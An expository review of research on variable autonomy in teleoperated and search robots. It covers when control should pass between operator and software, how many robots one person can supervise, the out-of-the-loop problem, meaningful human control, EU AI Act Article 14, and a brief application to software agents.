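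The controller is hierarchical because its rules have an order of priority, with safety at the top. In simplified form, they are:

1. If the operator is looking away and the robot is driving itself, leave it alone.
2. If the operator is looking away during teleoperation, switch to autonomy, unless the robot is standing still at a place the operator is exploring.
3. If the operator is exploring by hand, don't interfere.
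4. Otherwise, compare the robot's progress with the planner's, as before.

Thirteen people used the old and new controllers in a simulated disaster site, where they had to examine five points of interest and judge rotated shapes as a second task. Both the experimenters and the participants counted conflicts.

| Average per run | Old controller | Hierarchical controller |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts, counted by experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
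| Conflicts, counted by participants | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Switches by the software | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| Collisions | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Time | 283 seconds | 272 seconds |
| Workload | 43.7 | 40.0 |

The differences in time and workload could easily be due to chance, but the new controller clearly reduced conflicts and collisions. Ten of the 13 people had no collisions with it, compared with five before. Conflicts still occurred about once a minute, by the experimenters' count.

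The experiment also had no human-initiative condition, in which only the operator can switch control. It shows that the new controller is better than the old one, but not that it is better than leaving the switching to the operator, which would avoid conflicts with the software over when to switch.

The rules also have weaknesses. An operator can face the screen while thinking about something else. If the robot gets stuck while driving itself and the operator is looking away, the first rule keeps it in autonomy. This avoids handing control to someone who isn't watching, but the robot may stay stuck until the operator looks back.

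### How much of the benefit was practice?

In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019) tested how much learning affected their results. Twenty people each did five runs through a larger simulated maze with a victim at the far end, ten using human-initiative control and ten using mixed-initiative control. Sensor noise and a set of rotated shapes each appeared once per run, for 30 seconds, at unpredictable times.

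Every participant had 20 to 25 minutes of training and had to pass a test course before the experiment, but average times still fell from 290.8 to 280.1 seconds with human-initiative control and from 291.5 to 281.6 with mixed-initiative control. An experienced operator, who was one of the experimenters, took 273 and 272 seconds, so the participants probably had more to learn even after over an hour of practice.

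By the last run, the two methods were about equally fast, and a true difference of more than about seven seconds is unlikely. Workload was higher with mixed-initiative control (37.5 compared with 31.0), but this difference could be due to chance. Chiou and colleagues concluded that practice partly explained the earlier advantage of mixed-initiative control.

The experienced operator drove by hand about 40% of the time, roughly twice as much as the participants did on their last run, and the software never stepped in. On a simple route, such software may help little if the operator already drives well. A less skilled operator has more to gain, but may find it harder to tell whether the software was right to take over.

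### Faster, but less aware

A 2025 study by Tal Arie, Tal Oron-Gilad and colleagues, *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment*, compared letting the operator decide when to switch control (human-initiative) with letting the system decide (system-initiative). People guided a robot through a simulated office while doing a second task. The robot alternated between teleoperation and a mode in which it drove itself while the operator monitored it remotely.

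People worked more efficiently and reported a lower workload when the robot decided when to switch control, but they reported better situation awareness when they decided for themselves. The study relied on people's own ratings of their awareness, which may not match what they actually knew. Someone who has lost track of the robot without realising it might still give a high rating.

On the second visit to the Birmingham maze, people also finished sooner and reported less workload when only the software could switch. The Birmingham experiments didn't measure awareness directly, but the floor plans in the rescue scenario tested whether people knew where the victims were and where the robot had been. People made an average of 0.8 mistakes per run with human-initiative control and 1.5 with mixed-initiative control. This is the same pattern as in the Israeli study, but with only 12 people the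 difference could be chance.

The results as a whole conflict less than they seem to:

- **Task:** The software did best when the operator wanted only to reach a destination. It did worse when people left the route to look at something, which searchers do all the time.
- **Training:** The largest advantage for mixed-initiative control came from people who had already practised in the same maze. It disappeared when two separate groups had equal practice.
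- **Measure:** Letting the robot decide can look better on time and workload while making people less aware of what it is doing. A study that leaves out awareness would miss that cost.

A designer choosing between the two therefore has to know what the operator's job is. Losing awareness to gain speed may be acceptable when the job is to move a robot from one room to another, but it probably isn't when the operator has to tell rescuers where a victim is.

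### Novices step in sooner

Newer work suggests that the answer also depends on who the operator is. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels, using software from CSIRO's entry in the DARPA contest. They could step in once in each of four scenarios by giving the robot a new point to drive to. Everyone saw the same recorded behaviour until they stepped in, so the researchers could compare their timing exactly.

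The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experienced ones. The novices reacted to visible signs, such as a robot stalling near a wall, while the others gave it more time to recover on its own. The statistics probably overstate the certainty of this result, because they treat all 108 interventions as independent although each person supplied four. If the pattern holds, a robot that can usually free itself may need protection from novices who step in too soon, while one that can't may need to call an expert who is still waiting. Jiang and colleagues recommend letting people intervene on their own initiative and letting the robot request help.

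A mathematical model by Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, helps explain why a system might need both. It includes the chance that a person will actually override the robot without a request. In simplified form:

- D is how much the team would save if the person had control.
- h is the cost to the person of switching, such as the loss of attention to another job.
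- a is the extra cost of a request from the robot.
- p is the chance that the person's override goes ahead without a request.

An unprompted override is worthwhile on average if p × D is greater than h. With a request, the handover is certain, so it is worthwhile if D is greater than h + a.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is 2 and a is 1. If the operator is alert and p is 0.8, leaving the override to the operator is best when D is between 2.5 and 5. Above 5, the robot should ask, because even a small chance that the operator fails to act is too great a risk. If the operator is distracted and p is 0.25, the robot should ask whenever D is above 3. The case for letting the robot start the change is stronger when the operator is less likely to step in unprompted.

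In a test of drone altitude control, switching in this way had a lower cost than leaving either the human or the software in control throughout. Banik and Hovakimyan have not yet matched p to the behaviour of real operators. A robot would also need a good estimate of D. The Birmingham controller's trouble with hazard signs shows that a robot can badly misjudge D if it doesn't know the operator's goal.

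Conflicts can also arise when a person and software share the controls instead of trading them. *SAPS* (2026) tested ways for people to correct a robot arm run by a pretrained AI model. In simulated tests with 14 people, the model alone succeeded 8% of the time, and people teleoperating the arm succeeded 44% of the time. When people could take over from the model, success rose to 66%. Blending their commands equally with the model's achieved only 44%.

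Blending also failed to reduce workload in simulation, probably because one task required people to keep moving against the model. On a real robot arm, with 13 people, both methods reduced workload. So a model that usually fails alone can still help a person who can overrule it, but a fixed blend can end up combining opposing commands from the person and the model.

### Students on flat floors

Most participants in the second Birmingham maze experiment and in the rescue scenario were men in their early twenties, and many played video games. Panagopoulos and colleagues point out that operators in the field are usually experts or have had extensive training. The participants were also rested, and their runs lasted only five to seven minutes. They knew to expect noise and distracting tasks, though not always when. It is not known whether they would have switched control as sensibly in the tenth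 hour of a shift.

The floors were flat, so people and software disagreed mainly about where to go. On rubble, they could also disagree about whether the robot can cross the ground ahead. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a review of how people and robots judge terrain, warns that such disagreements can cause conflicts over control, and that little evidence from the operator's side exists to explain them.

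The Birmingham controller would have a more basic problem in a collapsed building, because it needs a map, a destination and a reliable estimate of the robot's position. The robots at the World Trade Center had none of these when they entered a void. Ground robots in such places stood still about half the time, often because the operator was looking around. Software that treats standing still as failure would keep trying to take over from an operator who was searching properly.

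Chiou and colleagues argue that a robot's ability to switch control by itself would be most valuable if the radio failed or the operator were suddenly incapacitated, but their experiments tested neither case.

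## How well can an operator who has looked away take over again?

When an operator turns from one robot to another, the first robot has to manage without new commands, much as it would during a long signal delay. Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001) drew this comparison in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* and reasoned that methods for coping with long delays, such as sending a robot a series of waypoints, should also suit a robot that its operator often ignores.

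The group sketched curves of how well it expected different robots to perform with and without an operator's attention. It expected a teleoperated robot to perform very well while someone attends to it and to fail almost at once when they stop. A fully autonomous robot would never perform as well, but its performance would not depend on whether anyone was watching. A robot with waypoints would fall in between, because it keeps working until the waypoints run out. These curves were guesses, and the group had planned but not yet run the experiments to test them.

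### How many robots can one person run?

Crandall and colleagues, including Goodrich and Olsen, later measured such curves, which required two quantities. Neglect time is the average time a robot can go unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long an operator must then work with the robot to restore its performance. Together, these two quantities make up the robot's neglect tolerance.

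The operator can help other robots while the first one runs unattended, so the most robots that one person can run is about

neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The division gives the number of other robots the operator can help during the neglect time, and the 1 is the first robot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help. One person can operate 60/20 + 1 = 4 such robots, returning to the first just as its 60 seconds end.

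If the operator also needs 10 seconds to work out what each robot has been doing, each interaction takes 30 seconds, and the operator can manage only 60/30 + 1 = 3 robots. With four robots, each would go 90 seconds without attention, which is 30 seconds too long.

Even three may be too many in practice, because the formula assumes that the operator never rests. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) uses the term "attention demand" for the share of a person's attention that a robot takes up. In the original example, each robot takes up a quarter of the operator's time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard the operator could run only two robots, since three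 would take up 75%.

The answer also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. If a robot has to work close to its best, the operator must return to it sooner, which shortens the neglect time and lowers the number of robots one operator can manage.

### Measuring neglect

In Crandall and colleagues' main laboratory study, 40 students guided simulated robots through mazes. They could work with a robot for as long as they liked, but after leaving it they had to spend a set time guiding a second robot or doing arithmetic. The researchers compared how fast the robot approached its goal with how fast it could have done so at top speed.

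After 30 seconds of neglect, robots with a list of waypoints were still working at about 40% of capacity. Teleoperated robots and robots told only what to do at the next junction had dropped to around zero.

Eight students then repeated the test with a real robot in a condemned building, playing Tetris while they neglected it. The robot again coped with neglect better when it had waypoints. But under supervision it performed better when it took one instruction at a time, largely because its estimate of its own position was often wrong, which put the waypoints in the wrong places.

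The group also used measurements from 13 people to predict how quickly another 24 would finish a search with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex ones, people whose robots needed frequent instructions finished much sooner than predicted. They had stationed the robots in different parts of the maze and ignored each one until a goal appeared nearby.

This worked because any robot could collect any goal, whereas the formula assumes every robot has a job no other robot can do. The predictions still ranked the teams almost correctly, so the method seems more useful for comparing designs than for setting crew sizes.

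Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, gave each of eight people 18 simulated robots and a maze with ten targets, and counted how many robots were active at once. The average was 1.5 for robots that stopped at every obstacle and 5.1 for robots that could plan a way round nearby ones. With fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1. The number of robots a person can keep active at one site is therefore a poor guide to the number at another, even with the same robots and controls.

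Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without any operators, by timing how long a robot could run before it got stuck. The times were consistently too long. Real operators stepped in earlier, either because they saw a dead end coming or because they did not trust the robot to handle it. An operator who watches a robot out of distrust gains no time for other robots, however capable the watched robot is. The simulated robots never crashed or broke down, so operators would probably trust real ones less.

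### Two robots in trouble at once

The formula assumes that robots need help one at a time and that the operator always knows which one needs it. If all four robots in the invented example stop together, the last one waits a minute before the operator starts to help it.

Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the interaction time:

neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

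Waiting time includes time in a queue and time before the operator notices a problem. If the robots in the example wait an average of 40 seconds, one person can run 60/(20 + 40) + 1 = 2 of them. This correction is rough because it treats the operator as busy with a robot whenever that robot is waiting, even if the operator hasn't noticed its problem.

Cummings and Mitchell measured such waits by asking 12 people, most of them with military and flying experience, to supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in queues, but 264 seconds because the operator had not realised that they needed attention. Including all the waits cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

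The researchers assumed that an operator who did nothing while a drone needed help was unaware of the problem, so they would have misclassified someone who was sitting still and thinking about it. Also, only three people used each version of the software. Still, the large gap between 35 and 264 seconds suggests that overlooking a robot in trouble can be a bigger problem than being too busy to help it.

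One version of the software, which highlighted busy periods in the schedule and suggested changes, made matters worse because operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. In the busier sessions, operators overlooked problems for significantly less time with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons unless they vetoed it within 30 seconds.

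Cummings and Mitchell could not measure how long operators took to reorient themselves when switching between drones. They could record when an operator clicked on a drone, but not when the operator understood its situation.

### Catching up from a recording

In its slides, SA Technologies, Mica Endsley's company, treats detecting a failure and understanding the state of the system as separate parts of the out-of-the-loop problem. The assembly robots at Carnegie Mellon could call for help, so the operator did not have to detect failures that the robots recognised themselves, but still had to understand what had gone wrong.

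Sellner and colleagues thought a short recording might help, so the system stored the last few seconds of data and could replay them when a robot called. Their second experiment tested how much to show. It compared four displays:

- video from the Roving Eye, the robot that carried the cameras;
- the same video with a computer drawing of the beam and the node;
- the same video with two more, one looking down from the Crane and one from outside the work area;
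- all of these together.

The recordings lasted 5, 10 or 20 seconds, and the fourth option was a still picture. The 32 participants read about the task and saw one example of each of seven faults. They then played a video game, which stood in for another job, and stopped at intervals to look at a failed attempt to dock a beam and identify which of the seven faults had made the robot ask for help. Each participant did this 24 times, using four of the 16 combinations of display and length.

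More information generally made people more accurate. They did best with 20-second recordings and were significantly more accurate with the extra videos than with the Roving Eye's video alone. Adding the drawing to all the videos made no significant difference.

The time participants took to answer did not change steadily with the amount they were shown. They were quickest with a 5 to 10 second recording of the Roving Eye's video, with or without the drawing. They took longer with a still picture, even though they could answer it at once and had to watch a recording to the end. Seeing movement apparently saved them more time than they spent watching. A 20-second recording took more time to watch than it saved, partly because nobody could answer in less than 20 seconds.

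Adding videos also slowed people down, but adding the drawing did not. Sellner and colleagues think this is because combining several camera views takes mental effort, while the drawing shows some of that information already combined. They had no direct evidence for this explanation.

Whether a slower, more accurate display is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people diagnose 70% of faults correctly in 15 seconds with a short recording, and 85% in 25 seconds with a fuller one. If a wrong diagnosis wastes two minutes, the expected times are

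15 + 0.30 × 120 = 51 seconds with the short recording, and

25 + 0.15 × 120 = 43 seconds with the fuller one.

The fuller recording is better if a mistake wastes more than about 67 seconds. Sellner and colleagues didn't measure how much time mistakes wasted, because the test ended with the diagnosis and nobody had to repair anything.

The participants were also beginners choosing from a list of known faults. An expert might need less information, and diagnosing an unfamiliar fault might take much more. Since nobody in the experiment had watched the robots throughout, the experiment shows how to bring an operator up to date but not how much the operator lost by looking away.

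### When the automation stops working

Human-factors researchers have studied that loss by having people work with automation and then making it fail. In a 1995 paper, Endsley and Esin Kiris reported an experiment in which people solved car-navigation problems with an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a decision. The program's role ranged from none, through giving advice, to deciding alone while the participant watched. The program then failed, and the participants had to continue without it.

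After the automation failed, people who had worked with it took longer to make decisions than people who had worked by hand, and those who had only watched were the slowest. They could still report the basic facts of the situation (level 1 awareness, in Endsley's terms), but they were worse at explaining what those facts meant (level 2). Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it, so even an operator who watched the screen closely could be slow to take over.

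In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber divided the work a computer can take over into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task with various combinations of these parts automated and with occasional failures.

Having the computer carry out the actions helped performance most while everything worked, but made recovery from failures worse. Having the computer select the option lowered workload and, more surprisingly, raised awareness, so more automation did not always mean less awareness.

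Kaber, Emrah Onal and Endsley (2000) studied people operating a simulated remote-controlled robot that handled nuclear materials. While the automation worked, people performed better and reported less workload at higher levels of automation. When it failed and they had to control the robot manually, they did better if they had been working at a lower level. They also tended to stay more aware of the situation at lower levels. This experiment is the most directly relevant one, but because the robot was simulated, its operators did not have to deal with the poor pictures and unreliable position estimates that come with a real robot.

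### Do the costs rise with the amount of automation?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments from several fields. As automation increased, routine performance clearly improved and workload fell, though less consistently. But operators were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this tradeoff the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

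The costs seemed most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. For a rescue robot, that would be the difference between marking a warm patch in the picture and deciding where to drive next. The finding is not specific to rescue work, but it gives some support to Murphy's view that software should first help operators see and search.

Onnasch and colleagues summarised the experiments by statistical significance, so their analysis is better evidence of a general pattern than of its size. A designer can't use it to work out how many seconds an operator will need to take over a rover.

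Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) challenged the idea that the pattern holds in complex workplaces. They tested nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator and did not find the predicted trade-offs. Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had used an unsuitable kind of automation, had not measured routine performance and had assessed awareness in the wrong way. They added that the study might have been too small to detect an effect, and that the operators' own ratings partly fitted the pattern.

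Failing to find an effect is weak evidence against it if the test could easily have missed it. But a pattern found in simplified laboratory tasks may not hold for professionals who have years of practice and work in teams. The same doubt applies to the robot studies, many of which used students.

### Workload, awareness and recovery

People often explain the out-of-the-loop problem as a chain. Automation gives operators less to do, so they lose track of the situation, and this makes them slow to recover when the automation fails. These are three separate claims, and the evidence for them differs.

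There is fairly good evidence that automation lowers workload for robot operators. It did so in the telerobot simulation, in the Birmingham maze and, overall, in the assembly work at Carnegie Mellon. The main exceptions occur when the robot interrupts or resists the operator. However, the workload ratings cover whole runs, so they can miss a sudden rise in workload after a failure.

The evidence that automation lowers awareness is mixed. In the study by Arie, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, people rated their awareness lower when the robot decided when to switch control, and disaster specialists found it harder to keep track of a robot in autonomous mode. But in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the four versions of the software did not differ significantly overall in how long operators overlooked a drone in trouble. Awareness seems to depend on which part of the job the software takes over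 and what the operator does with the time it frees.

Lower awareness plausibly worsens recovery, but the evidence for this claim is the least direct. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, low awareness and slow decisions after a failure occurred together, but automation may also have slowed people down in other ways, such as by giving them less practice at making decisions. In the 1999 experiment, recovery was worse when the computer carried out the actions, which could reflect lost practice as much as lost awareness.

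A better test for robots would give every operator the same amount of automation and practice, vary only what operators know when the robot fails, and time the repair. Sellner and colleagues came close. Their displays changed how well people understood a fault, but the study didn't let those people take the controls and fix it.

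## What do these studies imply for keeping people in charge of semi-autonomous machines?

An operator who has worked out what is wrong with a robot also needs to be able to act on it. The studies of spacecraft, life-support systems and rescue robots suggest that people need eight things to stay in charge of a semi-autonomous machine, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| What the operator needs | Where the evidence comes from | How strong it is |
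|---|---|---|
| A tested way to stop the machine | Deep Space 1, whose controllers could disable Remote Agent with one command | A real mission, but only one, and the operators held back from using the command while they diagnosed the fault |
| A way to query it before stopping it | Remote Agent's halt, when operators sent commands to find out its state | One incident, though with a real fault that nobody had prepared |
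| Partial takeover | 3T in Houston, where engineers suspended one procedure and left the rest running | Months of practical use, but no comparison with an all-or-nothing system |
| A clear display of the current mode | The Idaho search robot, whose operators sometimes fought its software for control | Observations of beginners, not a test of displays |
| Requests for help that come early enough | The Carnegie Mellon assembly robots, which could not report failures they had missed | Clear reasoning, but only two operators |
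| Time to regain awareness | Carnegie Mellon's test of recordings, and experiments in which automation failed | Several controlled experiments, mostly in simulation |
| Enough staff | The Miami drill and later reports of two or three people per robot | Consistent field reports, but no clear comparison of crew sizes |
| Practice in manual control | The 3T team's warning about lost skills, and the same experiments on failed automation | Weak, because lost awareness could explain the poor recoveries equally well |

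A team also has to test what happens after the machine stops, since halting a robot as it grabs a satellite could be dangerous.

### Four robots, one of them stuck

Suppose one supervisor runs four search robots that explore a damaged building by themselves, and one of the robots reports that it is stuck. The supervisor has formal authority over everything the robots do, but the rescue can still fail at any step.

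If the software waits through a long period without progress before calling an operator, the robot may already have dug its tracks into the rubble. Some systems can call sooner. *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* describes a giant excavator that can ask an operator for help when its chance of success is low.

A robot could also alert its supervisor when nothing has gone wrong. In *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) combined four signs into one score: noise in the laser scanner, hazard labels, radiation, and belongings such as phones and keys that suggest someone is nearby. A high score would alert the supervisor to a scene worth checking. In a test on a robot in a mock disaster site, the score changed with the surroundings. They left the harder step, using the score to make decisions,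 for later work.

A supervisor may not read even a prompt report from one robot because they are studying another robot's picture, which could show a victim. Operators similarly overlooked simulated drones that were in trouble.

Pressing the stop button, the obvious response once the supervisor notices what the robot is doing, could be a mistake. The robot may be backing away from a steel beam that is blocking its radio signal, and stopping it there could strand it for good. The supervisor needs to see the robot's tilt, its signal strength and the last few seconds of video before deciding whether to stop it.

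A supervisor may push the joystick and see nothing happen because the robot is in a mode that prevents it from touching obstacles. If the screen doesn't make this clear, the supervisor may give up on a working robot.

If the screen shows the mode, the supervisor can switch to manual driving. Ideally, the software would keep monitoring for rollovers while the supervisor drives. If the only alternative to autonomy is full manual control, the supervisor loses the rollover warning just when the robot is most likely to tip over. The supervisor may also have gone months without driving a robot by hand.

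Meanwhile, the other three robots need attention. If each can work alone for one minute and the rescue takes three, each stands idle for two minutes, and the team loses a total of six minutes of searching. Nobody is looking at the possible victim either, though a second person could.

These chances of failure add up. Suppose the robot has to detect the problem in time, and the supervisor has to notice the report, understand it, recognise the mode, take over the right part of the job and drive the robot free. If each of these six steps independently works 90% of the time, the rescue succeeds about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). A supervisor who gets one step wrong may have time to try again, which would raise the figure. Exhaustion could lower it by making several steps go wrong together.

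### Planning for less autonomy than promised

Having one person supervise four robots is reasonable only if the robots are as capable as their designers expect, which is risky to assume. In response to Robin Murphy's case studies, David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, proposed "Robin Murphy's Law", which states that deployed robots fall short of their intended autonomy. The law also predicts that this shortfall will create or worsen a lack of ways for the robots to coordinate with the people they are supposed to help.

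For oversight, the shortage of equipment for human operators matters more than the missing autonomy. A designer who expects a robot to find its own way has little reason to provide a good joystick or a second operator's seat, so the crew lacks both when the robot turns out to need driving.

When robots can work alone for less time, a team may need more supervisors. In the earlier invented example, one person could run four robots because each could work alone for 60 seconds and then needed 20 seconds of help. If rubble cuts the 60 seconds to 30, the neglect-time formula gives 30/20 + 1 = 2.5 robots per person, which in practice means two. A team that brought one supervisor for four robots would then need a second.

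The law generalises from case studies and does not predict how large the shortfall will be. CSIRO's robots needed very little direct driving in Brisbane, but that was a prepared test site. Crews can also cause the shortfall themselves if they distrust a robot's autonomy and teleoperate it even when it could do some of the work.

*Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-day exercise in Karlsruhe, Germany, that showed how hard the work can be when robots have no autonomy. The researchers took part as trainee operators with KHG, an organisation that the German nuclear industry set up in 1977 to respond to accidents. KHG teleoperates all its robots.

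In the main mission, the operator drove a robot with an arm to a mock-up of a contaminated room. To open the door, the operator had to hook the handle with a wire loop, then move the arm while reversing the robot. Inside, the operator had to find an object the size of an AA battery, put it into a shielded container, close the lid and drive the robot out the way it had come.

The mission took about 65 minutes on average. Two of the three trainees needed help from a safety spotter near the robot to get it out, which would be dangerous or impossible in real radiation. As they tired, operators made many unnecessary movements. A second robot, with its own operator, followed the first to film it from outside, so the job took two people, much as in Miami.

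Chiou and colleagues separate the difficulty of seeing through the robot's cameras from the difficulty of controlling its movements. Better pictures would help operators see but would not make the arm much easier to work, so they want software to take over some of the control. Murphy had advised researchers to start by helping rescue operators see and search. The recommendations may differ because the Karlsruhe operators had to handle objects as well as look for them.

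The studies mainly propose letting operators call on autonomy when they need it. An operator might look around while the robot drives itself through a safe area, use steering assistance near hazards, and return to teleoperation for delicate movements. The studies also suggest that researchers join realistic exercises and that responders test new functions there, since responders are wary of technology that nobody has evaluated thoroughly.

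Competitions could also help, but many now focus on autonomy and give operators little or no part. Chiou and colleagues suggest giving higher scores to teams that systematically combine teleoperation and autonomy, testing essential functions with people involved, and adding tasks that specifically test cooperation between people and robots. The rescue contests of 2002 to 2004 had the opposite fault, since their rules did little to reward autonomy.

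KHG's professional operators told the researchers informally that they would welcome a gradual introduction of autonomy, but the researchers collected no formal data because they did not want to disrupt the exercise. Some of the researchers had also studied variable autonomy for years, so they were likely to see it as the remedy. The exercise is good evidence of the strain on operators, but nobody in Karlsruhe tried variable autonomy.

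### Does a person in the loop have control?

Engineers describe a person who takes part in every decision as "in the loop", and one who supervises and steps in when necessary as "on the loop". A person in either role may still be unable to change what happens. People who want a stronger standard often call for "meaningful human control". According to the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway?*, the phrase first appeared in a 2013 report on autonomous weapons by the British organisation Article 36, and there is still no agreement on how much control is enough.

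Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) argue in *Let Me Take Over* that variable autonomy can provide meaningful human control. They start from two conditions that philosophers had proposed for such control. The system must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understands and accepts responsibility for it. Both conditions may fail if the supervisor lacks information or controls only a minor part of the system.

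Variable autonomy helps, in their view, because designers have to decide which parts of a system's autonomy can change, who can change them, and how, when and why. Designers also have to give each person enough information to act. After an accident, investigators could use these decisions to find out who was responsible for what.

Methnani and colleagues' main example is the Apple Card. Customers complained that its software gave men much higher credit limits than their wives. New York's financial regulator did not find unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to complaints. Customers had to wait six months before they could appeal. Methnani and colleagues argue that with variable autonomy, someone at Apple would have had the information and authority to examine and correct a decision.

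The example stretches the term, because it is close to an ordinary appeals procedure. A bank can reconsider a credit limit next week, whereas a supervisor may have only seconds to save a robot. Clear roles make it easier to assign blame, but the supervisor of the four robots had a clear role and could still fail at every step. Methnani and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they warn that a person may be unable to take over at once in a high-risk situation, and that the system should not count on a response.

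In their survey *Who's in charge here?*, Methnani and colleagues (2024) found that research on variable autonomy in robots had mostly overlooked transparency and explanation. This is awkward for the argument that variable autonomy is a form of meaningful control, because transparency is one of the main things supposed to make it so, and adding a way to switch modes does not provide it.

The legal scholar and social scientist Ben Green is more sceptical of human oversight in general. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, for instance by reviewing a recommendation before acting on it. Green concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The policies may then do harm, because an agency can cite the human reviewer as a reason to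 trust a faulty algorithm.

Part of the problem is that overseers often work to a tight schedule and have many cases to review, as Green pointed out in comments reported in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). A supervisor with four robots would face a similar difficulty.

One reply is that Green's evidence comes from officials judging recommendations, while a robot operator can often see the machine fail and correct it. The engineers in Houston corrected 3T many times, and the Deep Space 1 team found a fault that the onboard diagnosis could not. But these people knew their systems extremely well and often had hours to think. Their success shows that oversight can work when people have that knowledge and time, which most of the policies Green criticises do not guarantee.

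Another reply is that removing the person could make matters worse, since nobody would catch the failures that a machine misses. However, Green does not recommend unsupervised algorithms. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can do the proposed oversight, before the public reviews and approves the plan. Methnani and Green therefore agree that a person's presence is not enough. It is fair to demand the same kind of evidence for variable autonomy. For example, a fire service could be asked to show that its supervisors can free a stuck robot while three others keep working.

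In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) note that designers lack measures for checking whether variable autonomy gives people meaningful control. They consider a firefighting robot that makes ordinary decisions itself but leaves a person the moral ones, such as whether to risk firefighters' lives to reach a victim. The person can also step in if the robot wrongly treats a moral decision as ordinary.

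These studies suggest counting how often the person catches moral decisions that the robot fails to recognise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 moral decisions arise in a simulation. The robot recognises 16 and passes them to the person, who also catches one of the other four. The person therefore makes 17 of the 20 decisions, and that 85% looks good, but oversight worked only one time in four when the person was the only safeguard.

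Verhagen and colleagues would combine such counts with tests of situation awareness and interviews about the reasons for each outcome. They developed the method with a focus group of five experts, so it is still a proposal. Its advantage is that it tests the person and the robot together, including in cases where the robot does not ask for help.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a class defined by their possible effects on health, safety and fundamental rights. The article does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed it, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date for systems in the act's list of sensitive uses as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026.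 For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

A search robot would probably come under the EU's rules for machinery. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, the European Commission has to add the act's high-risk requirements to those rules, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. The amended law's definition of a safety component excludes software that only assists the user or automates a task. A program that only plans an efficient route might therefore fall outside the definition, while one meant to keep the robot from hitting people probably would not.

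Article 14 overlaps with the lessons from robots in several places. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to monitor a system, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". That phrase covers the danger of stopping a robot on a slope or halfway through a grab.

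Article 14 omits or only implies other lessons. It does not mention partial takeover, a display of the current mode, or how early a system must ask for help. It sets no minimum time for an overseer to regain awareness and does not require practice in manual control. Article 26 of the act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

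The only use with a required number of staff is the remote identification of people by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The robot crews in Miami also had two people, but they divided the work between them, whereas these reviewers both check the same result.

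The general wording of Article 14 could still cover much of what is missing. It requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", with measures that suit its risks and level of autonomy. A regulator could reasonably decide that one tired person cannot effectively oversee four robots. But a company could meet the more specific demands with a manual, a warning and a stop button. For example, overseers must be able to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system, but people can know this and still rely on it too much. Much will depend on whether the standards require tests with real operators.

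### From robots to software agents

A software agent is an AI program that carries out a task on a computer by editing files, running commands or sending messages. Its user can either approve actions in advance or let it work and interrupt it if needed, a choice that Houston's engineers would recognise. The reasoning in the robot studies may apply to software agents, but the numbers do not, because the studies did not test such agents.

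The most obvious difference between these robots and software agents is speed. Spirit's drivers had a day to prepare each drive, and a person watching a slow robot often has a few seconds to react. A software agent can delete a file or send a message before its user has finished reading about the action. Interrupting the agent then prevents only the next action. For actions the user cannot undo, a stop button is a poor substitute for requiring approval beforehand or denying the agent permission altogether. The small program that could cut Remote Agent off from the rest of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft is a useful precedent.

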